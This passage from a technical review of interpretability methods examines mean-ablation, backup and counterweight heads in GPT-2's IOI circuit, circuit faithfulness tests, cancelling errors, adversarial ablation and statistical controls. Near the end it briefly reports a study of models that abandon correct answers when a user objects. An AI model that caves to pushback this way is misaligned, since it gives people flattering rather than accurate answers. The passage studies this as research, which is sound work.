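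This is less surprising for head 9.0, because name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer and 10.0 is in the next one, so ablating them cannot change head 9.0's output. The same is true of head 9.7. The ablation that gave the eight "backups" their name therefore cannot change what two of them write, although later layers may make more use of it.

Interactions can also make a larger ablation less harmful than a smaller one. Replacing the activations of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference between the correct and wrong names by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated.

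### Compensation as a straight line

An ablation shows how a later component behaves at one level of damage. Ahmad and colleagues, who placed each replacement value on a dose scale, used that scale to find out what happens in between. Recall that a dose of +1 leaves a neuron at its own value, 0 puts it halfway to its value on a statement with the opposite truth value, and −1 gives it that opposite value. Their experiment on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters works as follows:

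1. Take pairs of true and false statements that differ in a single fact, and measure how strongly the model favours the right verdict.
2. Find the core, the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict. Swapping them to their values on the partner statement removed between 53% and 57% of the effect.
3. Hold the core at a chosen dose.
4. With the core held there, replace a later component's activation with its value on the partner statement, whose core has received the mirror-image dose. The fall in the verdict score is the component's contribution at that dose.
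5. Fit a line to the contributions at doses +1, 0 and −1, then check it against new measurements at +½ and −½.

The later components were mostly single MLP neurons, along with some parts of attention heads. Ahmad and colleagues call them directions, because each adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled up or down by a single number. They chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. For most of them, the contribution followed what they call an affine law, which just means a straight line:

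$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The intercept, own, is what the direction contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict. The slope, γ, is the direction's coupling to the core. A direction is called a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes on the core's signal, and a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it works against the core.

A counterweight can look like a backup. Suppose own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5. In the intact model the dose is +1, so the direction contributes 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and hurts the verdict. Ablating the core brings the dose to 0, and the direction then contributes +0.2. A researcher who compared only these two states would see a harmful component become helpful. But the direction's contribution follows the same line, 0.2 − 0.5 × dose, in both states, and the ablation only removed the signal it was opposing.

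Of the 81 directions the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The lines predicted the half-dose measurements well, with an out-of-sample R² (the share of the variation in new measurements that a prediction accounts for) between 0.65 and 0.91 across the four models. The typical error was 9% of a direction's range of response.

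The weights partly indicate how strong the coupling is. Directions whose input weights point along the vector that the core writes tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 depending on the model. Whether a direction was a counterweight or a relay could not be determined from the weights. In this task, the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda had identified explained at most 4.5% of the change in the directions that Ahmad and colleagues checked.

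Mean-ablation does not put every prompt at the same point on the line. Suppose the average activation of a core neuron is 2, and consider three statements with their partners:

| Activation on the statement | Activation on its partner | Dose from writing in 2 | What the ablation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +1 | Nothing |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Removes the contrast |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | Swaps in the partner's value |

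The neuron distinguishes the statements equally well in all three pairs, but its overall activation level differs between pairs. Replacing its activation with a single average therefore leaves its effect unchanged on the first prompt, removes it on the second and reverses it on the third. Later components respond to these different changes, so the measured compensation will vary between prompts even if the components themselves do not. This could account for some of the noise that earlier studies reported.

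The same happens in GPT-2 small. Mean-ablating head 9.6 or 9.9 gives a median dose close to 0, as one would hope. But the dose falls outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of prompt pairs with head 9.6 and 8% with head 9.9. Below −1, the responses level off and no longer follow the straight line.

### Already present, or switched on by damage?

Wang and colleagues described backup heads as starting to copy the name only after a knockout, and McGrath and colleagues wrote of "actively self-repairing computations". Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the compensation is already present in the intact model, where later components constantly oppose the core, and that an ablation removes that opposition.

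A network's weights are fixed during a run, so each component applies the same rule before and after the ablation, but to a different input. The two sides disagree about how components respond to that change. A true backup would contribute nothing until the core's signal fell below some level, and then its contribution would rise, whereas a counterweight responds in proportion from the start.

The half-dose results and the studies of the IOI circuit both favour a proportional adjustment. Ahmad and colleagues repeated their experiment on this circuit with heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of ten later heads followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by backup head 11.2, at −0.13. This fits the large interaction that Erramilli found between the name movers and the negative name movers. Vaidyanathan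 and colleagues found that head 10.7 went from lowering the logit difference by 1.25 to raising it by 0.27 when the name movers were removed. In all three studies, which used different replacements, the main adjustment came from a head that was already active before the ablation.

A head that looks dormant may still be active. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the head contributes nothing in the intact model because the two terms cancel. Ablating it alone would have no effect, as with a backup head that is inactive in the intact model.

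But the evidence for straight lines is incomplete. Because the half doses lie between the points used for fitting, they show that the response is smooth but do not rule out curves other than a line, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. The contributions are also averages over hundreds of prompts, which could look like a gentle slope even if a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each prompt.

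Ahmad and colleagues looked for directions with recognisable vocabulary about truth, which might favour counterweights over other kinds of backup, and they say that the ratio of 52 to 16 is specific to this selection. Their main experiment covers one task, with the verdict read at a single token. The IOI test adds only ten heads in one small model, and two of them, backups 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response to the core. The study also does not rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and activate only under ablation. It is safer to conclude that much of what earlier studies called self-repair was already happening before the ablation, and that researchers should check for this before they call a component a backup.

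### Choosing which groups to ablate

A researcher who mean-ablates head 9.9 and finds almost no effect can repeat the test with the suspected backups already ablated. If ablating the head now lowers the score much more, the first ablation missed an effect. To make a claim about the intact model, the researcher should also ablate the head while holding the backups at their intact outputs, because removing them changes the network. The resulting drop is better evidence of the head's contribution than either earlier ablation alone, although the head may contribute something other than the name.

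A large effect from ablating a group of components shows that the group matters, but not that every component in it does. If ablating five heads together worsens the metric by 2.0 and ablating each alone has no effect, some of them must matter in combination, but one or two may contribute nothing. Leaving each head out of the ablated group in turn would help to identify these, unless two of the five are interchangeable.

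Testing every combination of heads is almost practical in a small circuit, but not in the whole model. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets. At the speed that *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports for GPT-2 small on 48 prompts, ablating each subset once would take a single GPU about 16 days. However, backups may lie outside the proposed circuit, so the search would have to cover all 144 heads in the model, which have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

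In larger models, testing every combination becomes impractical at much smaller group sizes. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and ablating them one at a time took 180 seconds. At that rate, all pairs would take about a day, all sets of three about a year, and all sets of four about 250 years. A study of single neurons would have far more components to combine.

The result of a group ablation can depend on which components researchers choose to remove together. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, then compared the two. When they removed random sets of heads, or whole types such as the name movers, the logit differences of the circuit and the model stayed close. They then searched step by step for the sets that produced the largest gap. The worst set they found produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of the sets found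 this way mixed heads of several types, in combinations that no hypothesis about the circuit would have suggested.

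## Experiments that mean-ablate everything outside a proposed circuit

Ablating a head, alone or in a group, tests whether a behaviour depends on it. Researchers also run the reverse experiment, in which they leave a proposed circuit intact, replace everything else with averages, and check whether the behaviour survives. If it does, they take this as evidence that the circuit is sufficient, meaning that it can do the task with only fixed averages from the rest of the model.

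Because the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, a backup head there can't compensate for another ablated component and mask its effect. But the experiment overwrites nearly all of the network, far more than ablating one head does, so a network that passes the test may work quite differently from the one the researcher set out to explain.

### Scoring the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues specified which 26 heads belong to their circuit and the token positions at which each one matters. These combinations make up 1.1% of the head-position pairs in GPT-2 small. They mean-ablated the other 98.9%, using averages over the sentences with three unrelated names, and the average logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10. By this measure, which they call faithfulness, the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

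They left the MLP layers running. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them left the model unable to do the task. So the experiment shows that the 26 heads and 12 intact MLP layers are nearly sufficient together, a weaker claim than the 1.1% suggests.

Later studies usually put the score on a scale with a fixed bottom as well as a fixed top:

$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

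Here F is the average score, M is the intact model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The formula gives 1 if the circuit scores the same as the intact model and 0 if it scores the same as the fully ablated model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this formula with mean-ablation to evaluate circuits made of individual neurons.

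The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. For example, leaving the negative name mover heads out of the IOI circuit should raise the logit difference. *MIB* points out that researchers have used faithfulness to mean both how well a circuit performs and how closely it matches the model, and it defines a separate measure for each. Leaving out the negative heads improves the first measure and can worsen the second. The second is the relevant measure for claims about what the intact model does.

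### Completeness and minimality

A high faithfulness score can't show that a circuit is the only one that preserves the model's performance. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and gives the right answer if either of them works. A researcher who finds only one of them and mean-ablates everything else will still get a perfect score. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this circuit non-uniqueness, meaning that two different circuits, possibly with little overlap, each preserve the model's performance to within a small tolerance.

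Wang and colleagues used this example to motivate a second criterion, completeness. A circuit is complete if it and the model stay close when the researcher removes the same components from both. For every subset K of the circuit, the gap

$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

should be small. In the example, let K be all of C₁. The proposed circuit then has nothing left, but the model still has C₂ and still gets the answer right, so the gap is large.

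The IOI circuit met this standard for random sets of heads and for whole types of head, but not for sets found by a step-by-step search for failures.

Their third criterion, minimality, checks that the circuit has no unnecessary components. For each component v in the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing v along with K changes the score noticeably compared with removing K alone. K is needed because components can be redundant. In the example, removing part of C₁ has no effect while C₂ is working, but has a large effect once C₂ is removed. Every component of the IOI circuit passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference. The researchers picked K separately for each head, usually starting with the other heads of its type. The test therefore shows that each head can matter under some ablation, but not that it matters in the intact model.

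They then compared their circuit with a naive version containing about half as many heads. It kept the name movers and two of the four induction heads, but left out the backups and negative name movers. With everything else mean-ablated, its logit difference was within 0.1 of the intact model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. By faithfulness alone, the naive circuit is the better explanation, even though it omits ten heads that directly affect the answer. This may be because the omissions offset each other, since backups raise the logit difference and negative name movers lower it.

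The naive circuit clearly failed the completeness test. Removing random sets of components, or all components of one type, hurt its performance much more than the model's. With sets found by the step-by-step search, however, the two circuits failed by similar amounts.

### How the score changes with the method

The 87% figure comes from one way of ablating the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and varied the ablation method one choice at a time.

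| Change from the original method | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from one three-name sentence instead of an average over many | Lower |
| Ablate heads outside the circuit only, ignoring token positions | Lower |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt and then average, instead of averaging first | Much higher |

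Ablating a connection changes what one component receives from another without changing what the rest of the network receives directly from that component. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular positions, so ablating connections position by position is the most direct test of their proposal. Under that test, the circuit's median score was well over 100%, which means it favours the right name more strongly than the model does. This is a worse match to the model than a score of 87% would suggest.

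The order of averaging can change the score substantially. Suppose the intact model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the score is 100%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The percentage for a prompt can become very large if the model's logit difference there is close to zero, and Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

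Even without the outliers, scores had an interquartile range of up to about 50 percentage points across prompts. The circuit also scored consistently higher on one of the two name orders. So it matches the model on average partly because prompts where it overshoots offset prompts where it falls short. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) looks at a related weakness, which is that a circuit can match a model's successes without matching its mistakes. One IOI circuit, found by an automated search, reproduced only 9.3% of the model's errors exactly. Giving errors half the weight in the search raised this to 37.0%. Replacing the excluded components with optimal constants still left large gaps on the IOI task, so a less disruptive replacement value doesn't solve the problem.

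Replacement activations can also favor a particular answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they instead replaced every activation with one from a prompt about a different athlete, it was right 0% of the time, because that athlete always played a different sport. A circuit tested with the second method therefore has to overcome a signal for the wrong answer.

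Recent work finds the same sensitivity in other behaviours. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports a circuit for refusing requests that recovers 85% of the model's refusal gap when the ablation uses activations from counterfactual prompts, but pushes the model towards compliance under a harder ablation. Cutting off scores at zero would have hidden this reversal. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the sensitivity by scoring the same sets of heads under removal and under patching in two directions.

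### Circuits in weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI mean-ablated the rest of the model both when searching for a circuit and when testing it. In their sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero.

They wrote 20 simple tasks in Python, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark or telling whether a variable is a set or a string. Each node in their circuits is a single neuron, a single channel in an attention head, or a single number that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, which makes it much smaller than an attention head.

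For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it:

1. Give every node an adjustable number. Keep the node if its number is positive, and otherwise freeze it at its average over the training text, at every token position.
2. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent to reduce the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept, leaving the model's weights alone. (Keeping or dropping a node is all or nothing, which gives no usable gradient, so they substitute the gradient of a smooth curve.)
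3. Move the cut-off until the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15. A model that gave the right token a probability of 86% on every prompt would have this loss.

They also fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits because the pruned models were often badly calibrated, though they said it was unclear whether this was principled. For each model and task, they tuned the search settings over 256 pruning runs.

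At any given loss, circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the reverse test, Gao and colleagues mean-ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, and performance collapsed. They conclude that their circuits are sufficient and necessary.

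The researchers' best evidence that a circuit reflects the intact model is a successful prediction about the circuit for closing nested lists. In that circuit, one head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head triggers a double closing bracket if the average is high enough. If the model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close a nested list with a single bracket. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. Nothing was ablated when the model made these errors, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of replacement value. However, it covers only one of the three circuits that the researchers worked through by hand.

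### Three objections to mean-ablation

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues developed causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that a hypothesis treats as equivalent. They argued against using averages, and Gao and colleagues answer three of their objections.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Averages can put the model in states unlike any it normally enters, with no principle behind the choice | This matters only if the circuit depends on the excluded nodes, and even then it should do harm far more often than good |
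| The effect on measured performance is unpredictable | It adds noise and makes circuits look worse on average, so it is unlikely to flatter them |
| Averaging removes variation that the model may depend on | Ablating the circuit itself destroys performance, which makes this less likely to be a serious problem, though it remains possible |

The first two replies are reasonable for a circuit that someone proposed before running the ablation, because an arbitrary disturbance that has any effect will usually make the output worse. But these circuits were selected by gradient descent for scoring well under mean-ablation. A search over masks can find a set of frozen nodes that happens to push the output towards the right answer, even if only one set in a million does, so the fact that most disturbances are harmful gives little reassurance about the best result of the search.

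The third reply supports a different claim from the one in dispute. Ablating the circuit tests whether the model needs the nodes inside it, but the objection is about the nodes outside it, some of which the model may also need.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing, which requires that a circuit still work when researchers replace any excluded node's value with any other value it takes on the training text. In early experiments, they found this standard much harder to satisfy than mean-ablation. Resampling gives each excluded node a value from some other piece of code, which adds noise to the circuit. Mean-ablation avoids this noise by fixing each excluded node at its average.

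They call mean-ablation "strictly weaker", which matches their experience but isn't true in general. One counterexample is the component from earlier whose activation is always +1 or −1, feeding a layer that uses only its magnitude. Resampling the activation does no harm, but averaging sets it to 0 and breaks the computation, so a circuit that omits this component can pass the resampling test and still fail the mean-ablation test.

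They argue for mean-ablation because patching between matched prompts misses part of some circuits, such as the nodes that copy the variable's name in the set-or-string task. Circuits also scored well much more easily under patching, but looked unsatisfactory on inspection. Mean-ablation over general code is more demanding because it removes more, and it produces more complete circuits.

### A replication using zero-ablation

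Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with small two-layer models trained on children's stories and mostly reproduced the central result. On two of three tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss, and on the third, two of the sparse models did.

However, Drori used zero-ablation after finding that it usually gave much smaller circuits than mean-ablation. The problems that followed are therefore evidence about searching for circuits with zero-ablation, and each needs a separate argument to show whether it also applies to mean-ablation.

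The first task was to complete sentences like "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she", which a circuit of around 10 nodes could do. Drori then made up a nonsense version where the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy.

The intact model cannot sensibly be described as performing the nonsense task, yet a circuit of 30 nodes can perform it. That is three times as many nodes as the real task's circuit needs, which Drori found "somewhat reassuring", but it is still few. The number of possible circuits helps explain why such a small one can be found, since a model with 10,000 nodes would have more than 10⁸⁷ different sets of 30. This argument applies whether the excluded nodes are set to zero or to their averages. Comparing the circuit's predictions with the intact model's,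 instead of with a list of right answers, would catch this failure, because the intact model would not produce the nonsense answers.

Another circuit for the real pronoun task included none of the nodes that determine where one head attends. In the intact model, that head attends strongly from the last token to the name, but in the circuit it spread its attention evenly over the sentence. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Mean-ablation could produce the same failure by freezing a head's keys at one average for every position, which gives all positions the same score and makes the attention uniform.

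Some nodes also changed function. In a circuit for a simplified IOI task, one node's activation depended on the gender of the first name, and the node raised or lowered the score of "him" accordingly. In the intact model, its activation at that position did not depend on the first name. A second example seems less serious to me than Drori suggests. A node that was positive on male names in the intact model became negative on female names in the circuit, which shifts its baseline but keeps the difference between the genders in the same direction.

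The clearest failure came on prompts outside the set used for pruning. Sentences in the simplified IOI task have the form "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the gender of the first name. The two names had opposite genders in every pruning prompt, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The intact model picked the right pronoun on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must rely largely on the first name.

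Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On same-gender prompts, many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, because they predicted the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. The model may also use that shortcut to some extent, which would fit its lower score on same-gender prompts, but a circuit made of the shortcut alone misdescribes how the model gets most of those prompts right. Mean-ablation doesn't obviously prevent this error, because the shortcut and the correct rule give the same answers on the pruning prompts.

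Part of the trouble comes from rescaling the residual stream. A circuit with few nodes writes little to the stream, so the final rescaling turns a weak push towards the right answer into a strong one. When Drori held the rescaling at its values from the intact run, the circuits had to be much larger. They did better on same-gender prompts in one model but worse in a smaller model.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, and leaves open whether training sparse models is a good idea. Although the runs don't test it, Drori thinks in hindsight that mean-ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she".

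One commenter on Drori's post was surprised that zero-ablation gave the smaller circuits, because they had generally found the opposite, but called the evidence that nodes change function "very crisp". Another compared the results to searching through enough odd pieces of metal to find one that works as a screw, which would not show that a screw's shape is unrelated to its purpose. A third reported similar trouble in a different kind of network analysis and suggested that it arises because a search can exclude nodes that matter individually but cancel each other out.

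### Errors that cancel

Suppose the model chooses between answers A and B, which are right equally often, and let s be +1 when A is right and −1 when B is right. The researcher keeps one node, which adds s to the output, and excludes two others, which add +4s and −4s. Since s averages zero, mean-ablating a node removes its entire contribution.

| Nodes ablated | Output | Margin for the right answer |
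|---|---|---|
| None | s + 4s − 4s = s | 1 |
| Both excluded nodes | s | 1 |
| Only the node that adds +4s | −3s | −3 |
| Only the node that adds −4s | 5s | 5 |

Ablating both nodes doesn't change the output, so the one-node circuit gets a perfect score. Ablating either node alone shifts the output by 4s, and in one case makes the model wrong every time.

The general rule follows from the variance of a sum. If excluded node i moves the output by dᵢ relative to its average, then mean-ablating all of them produces an average squared error of

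$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(d_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(d_i, d_j)$$

In the example this is 16 + 16 − 32 = 0. The experiment measures only the total, so it can miss large effects that negative covariances cancel. A search that rewards small circuits will favor combinations of nodes whose effects cancel, because it can drop these important nodes without penalty.

Wang and colleagues' completeness test would not detect this cancellation. The test removes parts of the circuit, and here the only part is the node that adds s. Removing that node gives an output of 0 in both the circuit and the full model, where the remaining terms are 4s − 4s. Detecting the cancellation requires restoring some of the excluded nodes and comparing the result with the intact model. However, that test would wrongly pass C₁ alone in the earlier example, because restoring pieces of C₂ does no harm.

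Leaving out two nodes that cancel is not a mistake if the claim is only that the kept node can produce the model's answers. The claim that the other nodes play no part in the computation is harder to defend, since the intact model's answer depends on each of them offsetting the other. Anyone who used the circuit to decide which nodes were safe to edit would also be misled, because editing just one of the two could change the model's answer.

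### Ablating random and adversarial subsets

The proposed remedy is to ablate many different subsets of the excluded nodes, instead of all of them at once, and check whether the output stays the same each time. If a node is irrelevant, ablating it should not change the output, whichever other excluded nodes are also ablated.

The subsets to ablate can be chosen at random. In the example, ablating each excluded node with probability one half gives an average squared error of 8 instead of 0. But random subsets can miss cancellations spread over many nodes. Suppose 50 excluded nodes each add 0.4s to the output and another 50 each subtract 0.4s. Ablating a random half of these 100 nodes typically shifts the output by about 2, because most of the effects still cancel. Ablating only the 50 nodes that add 0.4s shifts it by 20. Adversarial ablation searches for such subsets by using gradient ascent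 to make the output as wrong as possible.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) built a method around this idea that works with weights instead of activations. They split the 24 weight matrices of a small language model (67 million parameters) into thousands of subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. Ablating a subcomponent removes some or all of what it writes. This is closer to zero-ablation than to mean-ablation, because no average replaces what is removed.

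On the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the subcomponents responsible in two ways. In the first search, the selected subcomponents only had to preserve the answer when everything else was ablated. In the second, they also had to preserve it under random and adversarial ablations of the excluded subcomponents.

| How they ablated the excluded subcomponents | Probability of "her", simple search (6 kept) | Probability of "her", adversarial search (150 kept) |
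|---|---|---|
| All of them, fully | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarially chosen amounts | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The adversary could destroy the six-subcomponent circuit's answer using only subcomponents that had been classed as irrelevant in the search, even though the circuit looks like an excellent explanation. Four of its subcomponents carry the information that "princess" is female forward to the verb, and two detect the verb and favour a pronoun. The same six also produce "her" for "The lady lost". A 14-subcomponent circuit found using random ablations failed just as badly against the adversary.

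Both circuits also give "her" a much higher probability than the intact model does, apparently because much of what the search removed was raising the probability of other words. Bushnaq and colleagues see this as another sign that small circuits misrepresent the model, but the objection also partly applies to their larger circuit.

A second example, comparing the circuit directly with the intact model, shows that a part the model depends on can look unnecessary when everything outside the circuit is ablated. After "< u , v" the intact model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Ablating a group of subcomponents in attention layer 1 (counting from zero) cuts this to 0.015, so the model evidently needs them. Ablating the same group in a circuit of 158 subcomponents, with everything outside the circuit also fully ablated, leaves the probability at about 1.000. It falls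 to 0.021 only when an adversary controls the excluded subcomponents.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that each of the 150 subcomponents in the larger "princess" circuit likely plays some role, since the search would otherwise have dropped it. But some may be there only to keep the circuit working under adversarial combinations of ablations that never occur in the intact model, so they may not help that model choose "her". The adversarial search therefore gives a safer list of what not to ignore, but less clearly a list of what the model uses.

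The adversary also has no natural stopping point. After 20 steps of gradient ascent against the full decomposition, the model's predictions had moved by a KL divergence (a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ) of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40.2. A strong enough adversary can exploit small random interference between parts, which a reasonable account would leave out, so Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable. One restriction they use when measuring robustness is to make the adversary choose a single pattern of ablations for a whole batch of texts, so it can't tailor the damage to each one. They suggest requiring enough robustness to cover the ablations and edits someone would realistically carry out.

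They expect the problem to affect any method that finds circuits by ablating everything else at once. The arithmetic of cancelling errors supports this expectation for mean-ablation, but their measurements come from removing pieces of weights in one small model. To test a mean-ablated circuit the same way, a researcher would let the adversary choose which excluded activations to replace with their averages and which to leave unablated. An obvious first test for the IOI circuit is to restore the negative name movers to the naive version without the backups and measure how far the logit difference falls.

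## Controls and held-out data in ablation studies

Drori's nonsense task provided a baseline for the real circuits, and single ablations need one too. Almost any change to a network does some damage, so a fall in the logit difference after mean-ablating head 9.9 means little until the researcher knows how far it falls after ablating other heads.

Choosing a head because it had the largest measured effect also biases the estimate of that effect upward. Suppose all 144 heads in GPT-2 small have a true effect of 0.10, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of the 144 measurements will be about 0.23 on average, but the same head will show an effect of about 0.10 on new data. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it in online experiments,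 where the bias grows with the noise and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. Measuring the chosen head again on fresh sentences removes the bias.

Testing many components also produces false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number tested. If no head in GPT-2 small had any effect, testing all 144 at the usual 5% threshold would still flag about seven.

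### Ablating the wrong numbers

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang audited some existing code for zero-ablating attention heads and found that it did not ablate heads.

A GPT-2 small layer joins the 64 numbers from each of its 12 heads into one list and multiplies the list by an output matrix. Each number the layer adds to the residual stream therefore combines numbers from all 12 heads. The code set 64 numbers to zero after this multiplication, so it removed a little of every head's output and left most of the target head's output in place.

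Huang compared this code with a corrected version that zeroes the head's own 64 numbers before the multiplication. In the test task, the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to produce the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. The same comparison in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, gave a correlation of 0.001.

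Mean-ablation is open to the same mistake, since inserting the average after multiplying by the output matrix would freeze a slice of every head's output. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* correctly inserts its averages just before the output matrix. A short automated test can catch the error. Huang's test checks that the ablation changes only the chosen head's 64 numbers and that switching it off restores the original output.

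### Scores that cannot move

GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of Huang's copying problems right and 0% of simple additions. Accuracy on addition cannot fall, so no ablation could appear to hurt it. When accuracy is near 100%, it can fall but often won't, because an answer counts as right as long as the correct word is still the most probable one. The average log-probability of the correct word on the copying task was −0.83, or a probability of about 44%, so that probability could fall considerably before accuracy changed.

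Huang instead scored the heads by log-probability, which can still fall on both tasks. But log-probability can mislead in the other direction. In Kousar and Zia's mean-ablation study, ablating L3B3, a block of the image classifier MambaVision, raised the average probability of the right class but lowered accuracy. The network had become more confident without getting better at ranking the classes. Kousar and Zia therefore also recorded the rank of the right class, which does not change when an ablation only rescales the logits.

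### Held-out data and matched controls

Huang generated 200 copying problems and split them in half before measuring any effects. Huang used the discovery half only to choose the five heads with the largest effects, and used the held-out half only to measure the effects again. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves (rank correlation 0.974). On the held-out half, ablating one of the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average.

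Huang compared this figure with two sets of controls, each with 1,000 random draws of five heads. Draws from the whole model had an average effect of 0.029. Draws from the same layers as the chosen five heads, excluding those five, had an average effect of 0.051. No draw in either set had as large an effect as the chosen heads, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 draws.

But this p-value adds little to the rank correlation. If the same five heads have the largest effects on both halves of the data, almost no other set of five can match them, so any network whose heads have stable, unequal effects would pass the test. The result rules out a chance finding in the discovery sample but not a systematic artefact. If zeroing head 0.0 does damage because zero is an unusual value for that head, it will do the same damage on held-out data.

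To test whether the damage was specific to copying, Huang subtracted the heads' average effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so ablating these heads also did about 0.27 nats of damage on addition, a task the model always fails. About 8% of random draws had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). In a larger run with 500 problems per task, the difference fell to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The result was much clearer in DistilGPT2, where the difference was 0.492 (p = 0.001). In GPT-2 small, the five heads may matter for copying mainly because they matter for most text.

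The same score, data split and control design can be used unchanged with mean-ablation. The list of heads and the size of their effects may differ, because GPT-2's average activations are often far from zero. Huang did not repeat the experiment with mean-ablation.

Mean-ablation also requires a set of inputs for computing the average, and ideally the researcher keeps these separate from the test inputs. Kousar and Zia took their averages from 256 of their 50,000 test images. When they rescored their effects on 48,000 images that had not contributed to any average, no effect changed by more than 0.024 percentage points. Overlap could matter more in a study that averages over a few sentences.

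### Choosing what to match

A control can overturn a claim about a component's role. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked the 324 heads of a biological model by how well their attention recovered known regulatory links between genes. Ablating the top heads did not hurt the model's performance, but ablating 20 random heads did. The intervention on the top heads was strong enough to detect an effect, since it changed the logits 23 times as much as the same intervention on random heads.

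Removing the same number of parts doesn't always make a fair comparison. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), removing the attention layers from a small Qwen model raised its perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) to 625, while removing six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average. The random results varied widely over five trials, possibly because some draws included a layer the model cannot work without. If so, the difference reflects the importance of that layer more than that of attention.

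The effect of an ablation should also be compared directly with the effect of its control. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Removing a residual-stream direction that predicted this behaviour from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made it switch to a wrong answer 4.8 percentage points less often on held-out questions (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.3). The negative control removed a poorly predictive direction from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The estimated reduction in switching was 2.1 points, with an interval that included zero.

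The two estimated effects differ by 2.7 points, which is about one standard error of the difference, so the data don't show that one effect is larger than the other, or that only the first direction matters. The control also comes from a different model. Removing random directions from the 7-billion-parameter model would have been a closer match.

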